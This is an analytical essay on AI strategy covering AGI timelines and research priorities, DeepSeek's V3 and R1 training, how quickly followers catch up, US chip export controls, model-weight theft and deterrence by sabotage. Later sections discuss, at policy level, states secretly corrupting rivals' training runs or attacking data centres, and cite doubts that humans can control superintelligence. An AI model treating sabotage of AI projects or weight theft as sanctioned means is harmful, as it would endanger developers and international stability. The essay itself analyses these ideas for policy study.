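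Ord discussed several of these considerations in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He recommended putting more effort over the following decade into setting the field's direction, building skills, and growing the field. That decade had ended by the time Lintz argued that much of the remaining time might be gone.

Two of Delaney's considerations lead to opposite conclusions because they start from different beliefs about how likely catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it is unlikely may expect most of the risk to come from unusually short timelines, and will want to work on those, while someone who thinks it is very likely may expect humanity to survive only if AGI takes a long time, and will want to improve the chances of survival in that case.

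The logistic success curve, which Delaney mentions, explains the disagreement. If the chance of survival follows this S-shaped curve as safety efforts increase, the benefit of a little more effort is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current chance of survival. This product is 0.25 when p is 50 percent but less than 0.05 when p is 5 or 95 percent, so extra effort does about five times as much good in the first case. Two people can therefore agree on when AGI will arrive and still prepare for different arrival dates, because they disagree about which dates would put the chance of survival near 50 percent.

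Option value is the consideration closest to Lintz's argument. Delaney points out that people who prepare for short timelines can make new plans if AGI turns out to be further away, but people who prepare only for long timelines may have no chance to switch. This doesn't apply to work that has to start early to succeed.

Rapid progress can also be a reason to postpone work. *You should delay engineering-heavy research* uses the "wait calculation" from space travel, in which a probe launched to Alpha Centauri in 2040 could overtake one launched in 2025 because of better engines. The post concludes that technical projects should wait unless their impact depends on timing. But a research team, unlike a probe, can adopt better tools partway through. If new tools doubled the team's speed after one year, a four-year project started now would finish in two and a half years, while waiting for the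 tools would take three. Waiting would save half a year of labour, which is worthwhile if the team has something more urgent to do in the first year.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord objects to choosing between short and long timelines. In *Broad Timelines*, he argues that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has an 80 percent interval of 2027 to beyond 2050 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though his most likely year is 2028 and his median is 2030.

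Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast of when the decisive period will come by American presidential term: 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after that and 24 percent for later ones. Kokotajlo is well known for short timelines, yet his forecast still implies a 72 percent chance that the decisive period comes after Trump's term. A strategy designed only for Trump's presidency would not account for this more likely case.

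Ord therefore argues that the whole community should hold a portfolio of projects. Governments, academics and civil society should do much more to prepare for early transformative AI. People who already work on AI safety may focus on it too much, although he says he doesn't know how they divide their efforts. A reader of the forum copy of *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* had a similar impression that the community neglects medium and long timelines. These remain impressions without a count of who is working on what, and Delaney suggests that someone do that count.

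If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the world could be very different by then. Different companies might lead, export controls might have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, and high unemployment might have changed what voters want from AI regulation. Ord therefore sees less value in plans that fit only present conditions, and less reason to compromise one's values to please today's company and government leaders. He also warns that the safety community could lose influence if it becomes known for failed predictions. Starting a field, building an organisation and training students all take years, but the benefits can compound. For example, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members donate much of their income, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined since.

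Greenblatt agrees with many of Ord's points but still thinks most people should focus on short timelines. He gives a 25 percent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years. He adds that such worlds are riskier, and that it is easier to design work for them because less will have changed. Most importantly, he expects, without citing evidence, that work designed for short timelines will usually remain useful on longer ones, while long-term work will be less useful if AGI comes soon.

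Another reader objected that Ord's range was too wide and should have been closer to the forecasts of Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. The same reader thought that much of the necessary work, such as getting politicians who take the risks seriously into powerful positions, would be the same whatever the date. A reader of Lintz's post had complained from the opposite side that the people around Lintz were in an echo chamber and had no good reasons to expect AGI soon. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said that AGI could still easily be more than a decade away and that AI systems improving themselves probably wouldn't set off an explosion in capabilities. Three months later, METR examined Anthropic's research speed-up.

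### Whether a 30 percent chance is enough

The value lost to delay can't by itself support Lintz's claim that a 30 percent chance of AGI within four years might be enough to make that scenario a top priority. Under an exponential forecast, that chance implies a median of almost eight years, and a five-year plan keeps 64 percent of its value.

If AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving within four years, the case for a project designed for that scenario depends on its leverage (how much more good it does there) and its overlap (how useful it remains if AGI comes later). Compare it with a longer project that helps only if AGI comes later. If the short-timeline project is useless in the later case, it needs to do 2.3 times as much good in its own scenario as the longer project does in the later one. If it does half as much good as the longer project in the later case, it needs only 1.2 times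 as much in its own. If it does more than 57 percent as much, it is the better choice without any extra leverage. Counting later futures as 1.4 times as valuable, in line with Forethought, raises the first two figures to 3.3 and 1.6.

Lintz's claim is therefore reasonable for projects that remain useful for a long time. A tested emergency plan for an AI company may be worth having in either 2028 or 2038, and Taylor and MacAskill note that work on short timelines also trains people who can move on to other problems later. The claim is much weaker for a project built around a particular official or a public prediction of AGI by a certain year. A good reason for one more person to choose short-timeline work is also not a reason for everyone to do so, because the best opportunities are taken as more people join, and each additional person has less leverage.

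Projects that would help on any timeline avoid much of this problem. A reader of Delaney's post asked for a matrix rating specific projects against different timelines, to show which do well on all of them. In the discussion of *Enough about AI timelines*, one participant argued that forecasts create panic and encourage listeners to quibble about dates, and that people can explain the danger of AI without them.

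### Who has the most reason to change course

People inside leading AI companies and in key government posts have the strongest reason to act on short timelines, because they can affect decisions now and their influence may not last. Delaney advises them to concentrate on very short timelines even if their forecast matches everyone else's. The safety community has close ties to the leading companies, but Forethought expects it to have less influence if other companies, a government project or China takes the lead.

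People in these jobs can also do harm by acting on short timelines. One reader replied to Greenblatt that Anthropic and others use the possibility of AGI arriving soon to justify reaching the frontier and then pushing it forward. If insiders reason this way, their response to short timelines could make timelines even shorter.

Experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately also have good reason to focus more on short timelines. Taylor and MacAskill think such people can plausibly reduce takeover risk enough in the 2027 scenario to outweigh the better future the 2035 scenario offers. They see particular value in detailed plans that use existing techniques. By the end of 2026, however, the 2027 scenario leaves only a year, so this advice now suits people who can contribute within months. Someone who would need two years to learn a new specialty should compare the later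 scenarios instead.

Funders face a more complicated choice because money is hard to spend well quickly. Taylor and MacAskill expect a shortage of skilled people, not of money, if AGI comes by 2027, and doubt that donors could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by then. They advise funders to plan for timelines closer to 2035, when there may be more organisations to support and perhaps AI workers to pay for. Lintz suggests risky investments that would pay off before AGI, but the money could arrive when little time is left to use it.

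*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year, and up to 35 percent in some cases. At the time, the community was spending at most 3 percent. In the donor model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the optimal rate never exceeds 5 percent a year, even with an aggressive AGI timeline, though its author doubts that the model is correct. Ignoring investment returns, a donor who spends 5 percent a year still has 81 percent of the money after four years, while one who spends 35 percent a year has 18 percent left. Because the models disagree, the case for spending more than 3 percent a year is much stronger than the case for spending 35 percent.

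Students have the least reason to abandon long plans. Delaney suggests that high-school students focus on longer timelines, and Taylor and MacAskill think that outreach to high-school and college students is worth much less if AI automates its own research by 2027. One reader of *Broad Timelines* found Ord's argument encouraging for people who are too young or have too few resources to make a difference soon, because a student can give up a career to act now only once. A five-year doctorate keeps 42 percent of its value if the median timeline is four years, but a student with little to contribute today would still gain more from finishing it than from leaving for work that someone else could do better.

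## What made low-cost competitors possible and how far behind they are

Many strategies from before 2025 assumed that only a few rich companies could build frontier models. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, released about a month apart, put that assumption in doubt.

### How DeepSeek built V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the model has 671 billion parameters but saves compute by using only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took less than two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek's engineers saved more time by using less precise numbers in many calculations and by having the chips exchange data while they were calculating.

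R1 followed in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they started from V3's base model, which had learned to predict text but had no further training as an assistant. They first made a version called R1-Zero through reinforcement learning alone, in which a model tries a task and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program then checked each final answer against the known solution, or ran the code on test cases, and gave the answer a reward r. Each answer's score depended on how it compared with the other 15:

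A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6 (ignoring a separate reward for correct formatting). Training shifts the model towards the kind of reasoning that produced the four correct answers. If all 16 are wrong, no answer is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some hard problems some of the time.

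R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training, without being given worked examples of how to reason. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It began writing longer answers and checking its own work, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the team added thousands of readable examples, more reinforcement learning, and a set of about 800,000 training examples that also covered writing and factual questions.

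R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, against 79.2 for OpenAI's o1, and was almost level with it in competitive programming. It was further behind on graduate-level science questions (71.5 percent against 75.7) and short factual questions (30.1 percent against 47.0). So R1 had caught up with o1 mainly where a program can check the answer. Guo and colleagues concede that the training data may have included reworded test questions from benchmarks released before 2024.

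### What the training cost left out

The widely quoted cost of about $5.6 million is for V3, not R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The calculation also doesn't measure what DeepSeek paid its staff or spent on buying chips.

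Turning V3's base model into R1 took another 147,000 chip hours, or $294,000 at the same price, about a twentieth of V3's training cost. This figure again excludes preparatory work, including trials on a smaller model. It probably mattered more to competitors than V3's cost, because a company that already had a good base model could now use DeepSeek's published method to add o1-style reasoning for very little money.

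A fair comparison for the $5.6 million is the cost of a similar model's final training run. People often compared it with the entire budgets of American AI companies, which is misleading. A reader of *The Game Board has been Flipped* cited Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. V3 was several times cheaper, but DeepSeek trained it more than half a year later, when everyone had better methods.

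The V3 figure had been public for about a month when Nvidia's shares fell, but R1's performance was new. On 24 January, R1 was tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in one ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. Lintz's readers guessed at two reasons for the fall. Investors may have feared that rivals could now copy an expensive model and give it away, which would hurt the companies that buy Nvidia's chips. They may also have expected more efficient models to shift demand towards chips for running AI, where Nvidia has stronger competition than in chips for training it. One reader asked why Nvidia should suffer at all when DeepSeek had used its chips. Lintz thought DeepSeek's methods might make compute more valuable, because more of it still produced a better model. DeepSeek had said that a lack of compute constrained its own work.

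### How long it takes to catch up with less compute

DeepSeek's efficiency was part of a long trend. Suppose a leader trains a model with an amount of compute C, and the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, the same result takes C/g^t. A rival with one kth of the leader's compute can match the original model when g^t = k, which gives:

t = ln k / ln g

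The answer depends heavily on g, and estimates of g vary. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites two studies of image recognition. One found that the compute needed for a fixed level of accuracy fell by 97.7 percent between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. The other, which ran to 2022, found that the compute needed halved every nine months, or fell about 2.5-fold a year. For language models, one of Lintz's readers attributed an estimate of fourfold a year to Amodei. The table also includes g values of 3 and 6 for illustration.

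| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Catch-up time with a tenth of the compute | Catch-up time with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 4.3 years | 8.7 years |
| 2.5 | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 4 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

The rival's own compute usually grows too. If it grows by a factor of h a year, the catch-up time becomes ln k / (ln g + ln h). If g and h are both 3, a rival that starts with a tenth of the compute catches up in just over one year instead of about two.

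This calculation gives the time a rival takes to match an old model. The rival may still trail the leader, who benefits from the same improvements. Pilz and colleagues distinguish the access effect, by which a given capability becomes cheaper, from the performance effect, by which a given budget buys a better model. If the leader always has ten times as much compute, the rival stays the same number of years behind.

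In practice, the leaders have also raised their spending fastest and kept some of their best methods secret, both of which widen the gap. The gap shrinks only if progress nears a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can now barely improve them. On this account, dangerous capabilities should usually appear first at the companies that spend the most, and later become available to many others.

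R1 fits this pattern, because OpenAI had already announced o3, its next reasoning model, by the time R1 matched o1. DeepSeek's results weakened the idea that a lead in compute lasts for years, but they gave little reason to think compute had stopped mattering.

### Copying, published methods and open weights

Efficiency alone probably can't explain how quickly some followers have caught up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used about 6.6 × 10^25 operations in training, a figure it calls speculative. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used about an eleventh as much. It came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against GPT-5's 150.0. With g between 3 and 6, the formula predicts a delay of 1.4 to 2.2 years. For efficiency alone to explain the actual delay, the compute needed would have to fall more than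 a hundredfold a year. The estimate for GPT-5 could be far too high, and an index can miss real differences between models, but other ways of catching up probably also mattered.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, helped make low-cost competitors possible. Guo and colleagues used 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by an earlier version of R1, to train six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters. The trained models reasoned better than the versions Alibaba and Meta had tuned themselves. A company can do the same with a rival's model if it can buy enough of that model's answers.

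It is harder to establish whether DeepSeek learned from OpenAI in this way. By DeepSeek's own account, the R1 team did not deliberately add OpenAI's output to V3's pre-training data, but the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. Distillation can shorten a follower's lag from years to months, but it doesn't by itself put the follower ahead, because somebody has to build the stronger model first.

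Competitors can also learn from published research. DeepSeek described its training method in detail, and Lintz expected every AI project to be able to use it. American companies had already become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues contrast OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-2 in 2019 with its 2023 report on GPT-4, which disclosed almost nothing about architecture or data. But ideas still spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. Lintz added that several forms of reinforcement learning seemed to work about equally well, in which case keeping one secret wouldn't protect a lead for long.

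Open weights remove the need to catch up, because users get the finished model without paying to train it. They can also run it on increasingly cheap hardware. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. It also summarises an analysis of R1, describing the model as rivalling o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost.

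### How far behind the followers are

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures a new open model's lag as the time since a proprietary model first scored at least as high on the same index. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag shows how recently proprietary models were at GLM-5.2's level, but it doesn't predict how soon an open model will reach 60.

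| Published | What the comparison covers | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

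The cyber result comes from GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index. That result is in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag on cyber tasks. So open models seem to be further behind in hacking and image reasoning than on broad indexes, though the furniture test uses only 60 photos.

The change from three months to four is too small to show that the gap is widening. Epoch AI put the gap at about 7 index points earlier and 8 later, and the margin of error for a single model is often larger than that difference. Comparing two models directly can also give a longer lag than the average. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old.

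These figures are for open models, but they are also a fair guide to China's position. Kimi K2.6 scored higher than Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba offers only through its own service, so China's closed models were not obviously better than its open ones. Lintz's estimate in January 2025 that China was 3 to 12 months behind has held up well, and most later measurements fall in the lower half of his range.

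Benchmarks may still make followers look closer than they are in practical use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, despite its high scores. That is surely an exaggeration, but Guo and colleagues themselves reported that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and had improved little on V3 in software engineering. But Cloutier and colleagues think two models from summer 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks (longer jobs that a model carries out with tools) that made Anthropic's products so successful. If they are right, low-cost models became practical competitors about a year and a half after the panic over R1.

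### What leaders keep private

All these measurements compare models that outsiders can use. The lag between the best private models is:

private lag = public lag + the leader's delay before release − the follower's delay before release

If a follower releases a comparable model four months after the leader, but the leader held its model for seven months before release and the follower held its own for two, the follower is really nine months behind. One of Lintz's readers estimated that OpenAI held GPT-4 for seven months. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, a publicly visible delay of almost four months. Followers' delays are mostly unknown. If a Chinese company also held its model for seven months, the four-month gap between releases would be about right.

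The same reader pointed out that a private lead can grow even without longer delays, because if AI speeds up research inside a company, a delay of the same length hides more progress. At twice the earlier pace, which is METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026, a four-month delay hides as much progress as an eight-month delay did before. Followers can copy what a company releases much more easily than what it uses only in its own research.

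### Whether Stargate could put OpenAI far ahead

Lintz thought Stargate's planned $500 billion investment, including $100 billion in 2025, might be an exception to the shrinking leads. The plan made him a little less confident that companies such as Anthropic were true competitors to OpenAI.

Even if Stargate had been fully funded, the catch-up formula makes it doubtful that OpenAI would have gained a decisive advantage. Stargate's budget would have averaged $125 billion a year over four years, while Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on data centres in 2025. If a rival could have used as much compute as Microsoft planned to buy, OpenAI would have had about 1.6 times as much as that rival. With g between 3 and 6, that is a lead of three to five months. The comparison is rough, partly because OpenAI has itself used Microsoft's data centres. To lead by one to two years, OpenAI would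 need about ten times as much compute as its nearest competitor.

The results since then also point to a close race. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159.4 points, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 156.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 156.2, and the margins of error overlap. A few weeks later Anthropic, the company Lintz had begun to doubt, had the top model on the index that yaroslavvb used. More compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times the training compute of GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher.

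This is an early test, because large data centres take years to build and Lintz was writing about AGI, not the models of 2026. Pilz and colleagues describe how a compute lead could become much more important if models become good enough to do research on chips and algorithms. The company with the most compute could then run the most automated researchers, and their discoveries could widen its lead. The case for a decisive advantage therefore depends much more on how far AI can automate research than on the size of Stargate.

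### Whether cheap copying slows progress

The reader who thought that DeepSeek should lengthen timelines compared AI to the drug industry, where nobody would pay to develop the next drug if a company could copy a rival's and give it away without consequences. The reader noted that OpenAI had in effect cut its prices twice since DeepSeek's release, and argued that price competition was a sign that products were becoming interchangeable.

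Others replied with the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Patients need only so much of a drug, but people might find uses for almost unlimited amounts of cheap AI. After a tenfold fall in price, total spending rises only if use grows more than tenfold.

The first reader doubted that lower prices would matter much to consumers, arguing that they had barely noticed an earlier tenfold drop because the real obstacle was that models made too many mistakes. Someone replied that cheaper tokens had helped make possible OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes long reports from many web sources. The first reader agreed that it was useful but predicted that most people would rarely need it.

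The prediction about investment has been wrong so far. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, and Imas and Garicano attribute AI's recent acceleration partly to faster growth in spending. Customers wanted much more AI than they were buying in January 2025.

Models became much better while prices fell, so we can't separate the effects of price and quality using revenue figures, and the figures don't prove the Jevons argument. The growth in Anthropic's revenue came from coding and agentic work that earlier models could not do reliably, which fits the sceptic's view that poor quality was holding back demand.

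Cheap copying may also become a bigger threat to investment now that the copies are more useful. With a lag of four to seven months, a company has about that long to earn money from a new capability before customers can get something similar for much less. It can keep many of those customers afterwards if they depend on its other products, or if even a small advantage is valuable to them, as in financial trading. It could also protect its lead by releasing less and using its best models itself. That would slow its competitors, but outsiders would know less about what the most advanced models can do.

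## Strategies that relied on an American lead over China

A lead of four to seven months limits what a government can do with it, as well as what a company can earn from it. Before 2025, many people in AI safety and AI policy wanted the United States to stay far ahead of China, but had two plans for using that lead.

### Winning first or slowing down

One plan was to build very powerful AI first and then set the terms for everyone else. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a version of it in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its rivals. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it.

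The other plan was to use the lead to slow down near AGI and work on safety while China was still catching up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that having a lead of one or two years rather than one or two months would matter a great deal for getting through this period safely.

Both plans rely on the same months of American lead, so if the US uses them to slow down, it can't also use them to dictate terms. Announcing the plan to win also makes a slowdown riskier, because a government that expects a rival to dominate it has a strong reason to speed up.

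Winning the race also helps only if the winner can control what it has built. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the US is L months ahead and China keeps advancing at its own pace. If the US stops completely, China draws level after L months. If the US instead continues at a fraction s of China's pace, the gap closes after L/(1 − s) months. In that time the US makes progress that would have taken it sL/(1 − s) months at China's pace. The extra time it has gained is the difference:

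L/(1 − s) − sL/(1 − s) = L

Slowing down can gain the US at most as many extra months for safety work as its lead over China, however it spreads out the slowdown. With a five-month lead, it could stop development for five months, or work at half speed for ten months and do five months' worth of development. Either way, it would gain five months.

The usable lead is probably smaller. Nobody knows exactly how far ahead the best private models are, so a cautious government would resume development early. All the leading American companies would also have to slow down together, since several are nearly tied. But if American companies have recently sped up and the follower hasn't, a lead measured from past releases understates the time the follower needs to catch up.

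The calculation changes if China advances mostly by copying US models, because it would have nothing left to copy once it matched the last one released. Let q be China's pace after that point as a share of its earlier pace. If the US has a lead of L months and pauses for P months, where P is greater than L, China ends up ahead by q(P − L) months of progress. The table assumes a lead of five months.

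| Length of the US pause | China's lead if it keeps its full pace | If it falls to half pace | If it falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months | 7 months | 3.5 months | 1.8 months |
| 24 months | 19 months | 9.5 months | 4.8 months |

A year's pause would leave the US badly behind China if Chinese progress didn't depend on American progress, but less than two months behind if China slowed to a quarter of its previous pace. The US could then copy some of China's work. Whether the US could tolerate even a two-month deficit would depend on how quickly AI was improving itself by then.

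### Whether China would overtake a slower US

Lintz left this question open. He doubted that anyone would ever know the answer well enough to convince decision-makers that slowing down wouldn't let China win the race.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies have relied on following American ones. DeepSeek's R1 reproduced an approach that OpenAI had already shown to work. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 sooner than efficiency alone can easily explain, so copying probably helped. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the real gap between China and the US was between originality and imitation, and that China would always be a follower unless this changed.

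But his company then did original work, because no recipe for o1 had been published and its engineers had to devise their own. Further progress also may not require brilliant ideas. If known training methods keep working, a company at the frontier could keep advancing by applying them with more compute.

On this evidence, China would probably slow down if the US did, though it wouldn't stop. How much would depend heavily on its access to chips, because China can use extra compute to make up for some of the guidance it gets from following the US. Export controls are therefore at least as important to a policy of slowing down as to a policy of racing.

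### What DeepSeek showed about chip controls

The US had restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, so when DeepSeek's R1 matched o1, the simplest reading was that the controls had failed. Amodei replied within days in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He argued that V3's cost roughly fit the existing trend in efficiency, and that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, some of which it could have bought legally. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get that many, he argued, the US and its allies might be the only ones with such AI for a while, and might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

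Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the history of the chips supports it. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules. The Commerce Department banned their sale to China only in October 2023, so V3 is evidence about a loophole more than about the ban.

DeepSeek's statements support him too. In the 2024 interview, Liang said that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

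Under the catch-up formula, controls that halve a rival's compute add roughly ln 2/ln g years to the time it needs to match a given model without copying, where g is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. If g is between three and six, the delay is about five to eight months. Copying can cancel most of this delay while the US is racing ahead and releasing models, but much less of it if the US slows down and leaves nothing new to copy.

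### How American chip policy has changed

Since then, the United States has tightened its controls on chip sales to China and then loosened them. Amodei had wanted to stop sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The Trump administration in effect did so in April 2025 by requiring a licence, but reversed course in July. In December it also agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw computing speed.

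Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that a rule published in January 2026 had officials review licence applications for H200 exports to China case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number that went to American customers, and laboratories in the US had to test the chips first. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the export-control bureau, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

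The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, but the Chinese government then restricted imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips. These restrictions did much of what the American controls had been meant to do. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. The first chips for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August, and James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November, several large Chinese companies had each received about 10,000 chips, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

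Over three months, at 40 percent of their top speed, 600,000 H200s could perform about 1.9 × 10^27 operations, or 28 times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for training GPT-5. In practice, several companies would have shared the chips and used many of them to serve customers. The figure of 600,000 comes from press reports and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. That would be only $4,000 per chip if those sales had covered all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong.

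Even if the true number is much lower, Beijing's choice suggests that it cares more about independence from American suppliers than about reaching AGI as fast as possible. A government convinced that the next two years would decide the future would be unlikely to leave those chips in storage. However, Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad.

To curb such rentals, the US government on 16 November limited chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The next day, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China and gave no reason. Jensen Huang, the most vocal advocate of these exports, had lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive the week before.

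US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own. He has an obvious reason to present the policy as a success. Huang had argued that shutting American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors, and James reports that those competitors now dominate the market. Bessent and James can both be right, because a protected industry can sell all its chips even if they are worse than foreign ones.

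### What theft would do to a lead

Lintz assumed that China would be able to steal the weights of American models. Theft would give China a leading model immediately, without repeating the research. If China stole the model at which the US had paused, the US would lose the lead that had allowed it to pause. A pause could also make theft more attractive, because the stolen weights would remain the best in the world for months.

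*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a company's weights and defines five levels of security. RAND judged that companies could not yet reach the highest level, which is meant to stop the most capable states, and would probably need government help to do so. One danger is theft by insiders. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software. The files contained technical secrets rather than weights, but an insider could take either.

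Stolen model weights are less useful to a country with fewer chips. With a tenth of the computing power, it can run only about a tenth as many copies of the model, which would matter a great deal if the copies were doing AI research. It would also lack some of the data and experience needed to build the next model. Theft therefore undermines a plan to use a lead to pause development more than it undermines export controls.

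### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Some strategists concluded that neither country could safely rely on a lead. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an alternative in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that no great power would stand by while a rival built an AI that could dominate it. A threatened state would spy on the rival's projects, then secretly corrupt its training runs and, if that failed, attack its data centres. Each side would expect this and hold back. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already exists in a basic form.

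The appeal for AI safety is that a slowdown could last longer than either country's lead, because the threat would hold both countries back for as long as it remained credible.

Deterrence would remain credible only if each side could tell how close the other was to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may miss the signs of a breakthrough or think they see one that hasn't happened. Missing a breakthrough lets a rival win, and a false alarm could start a war. R1 makes the problem worse because, although satellites can find a huge data centre, the chips that trained V3 could have turned its base model into a reasoning model in three days.

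The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to punish a country if it uses its weapons, whereas sabotage has to stop a country from building something. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the US and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, yet Iran went on enriching uranium. Attacks on AI projects might likewise delay them by some months and then have to be repeated, with a risk of escalation each time.

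Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the alternatives are worse. That may be true of an unrestrained race. But deterrence works best when each side can see the other's projects clearly, and governments that allowed this would already be well on the way to an agreement.

### What an agreement would have to verify

If both countries slow down together, the time they gain depends on whether each can detect cheating by the other, and no longer on who is ahead. Inspectors would need to know where the large stocks of advanced chips are and whether anyone is using them to train a model beyond the agreed limit. They would also need some assurance that neither country has hidden data centres.

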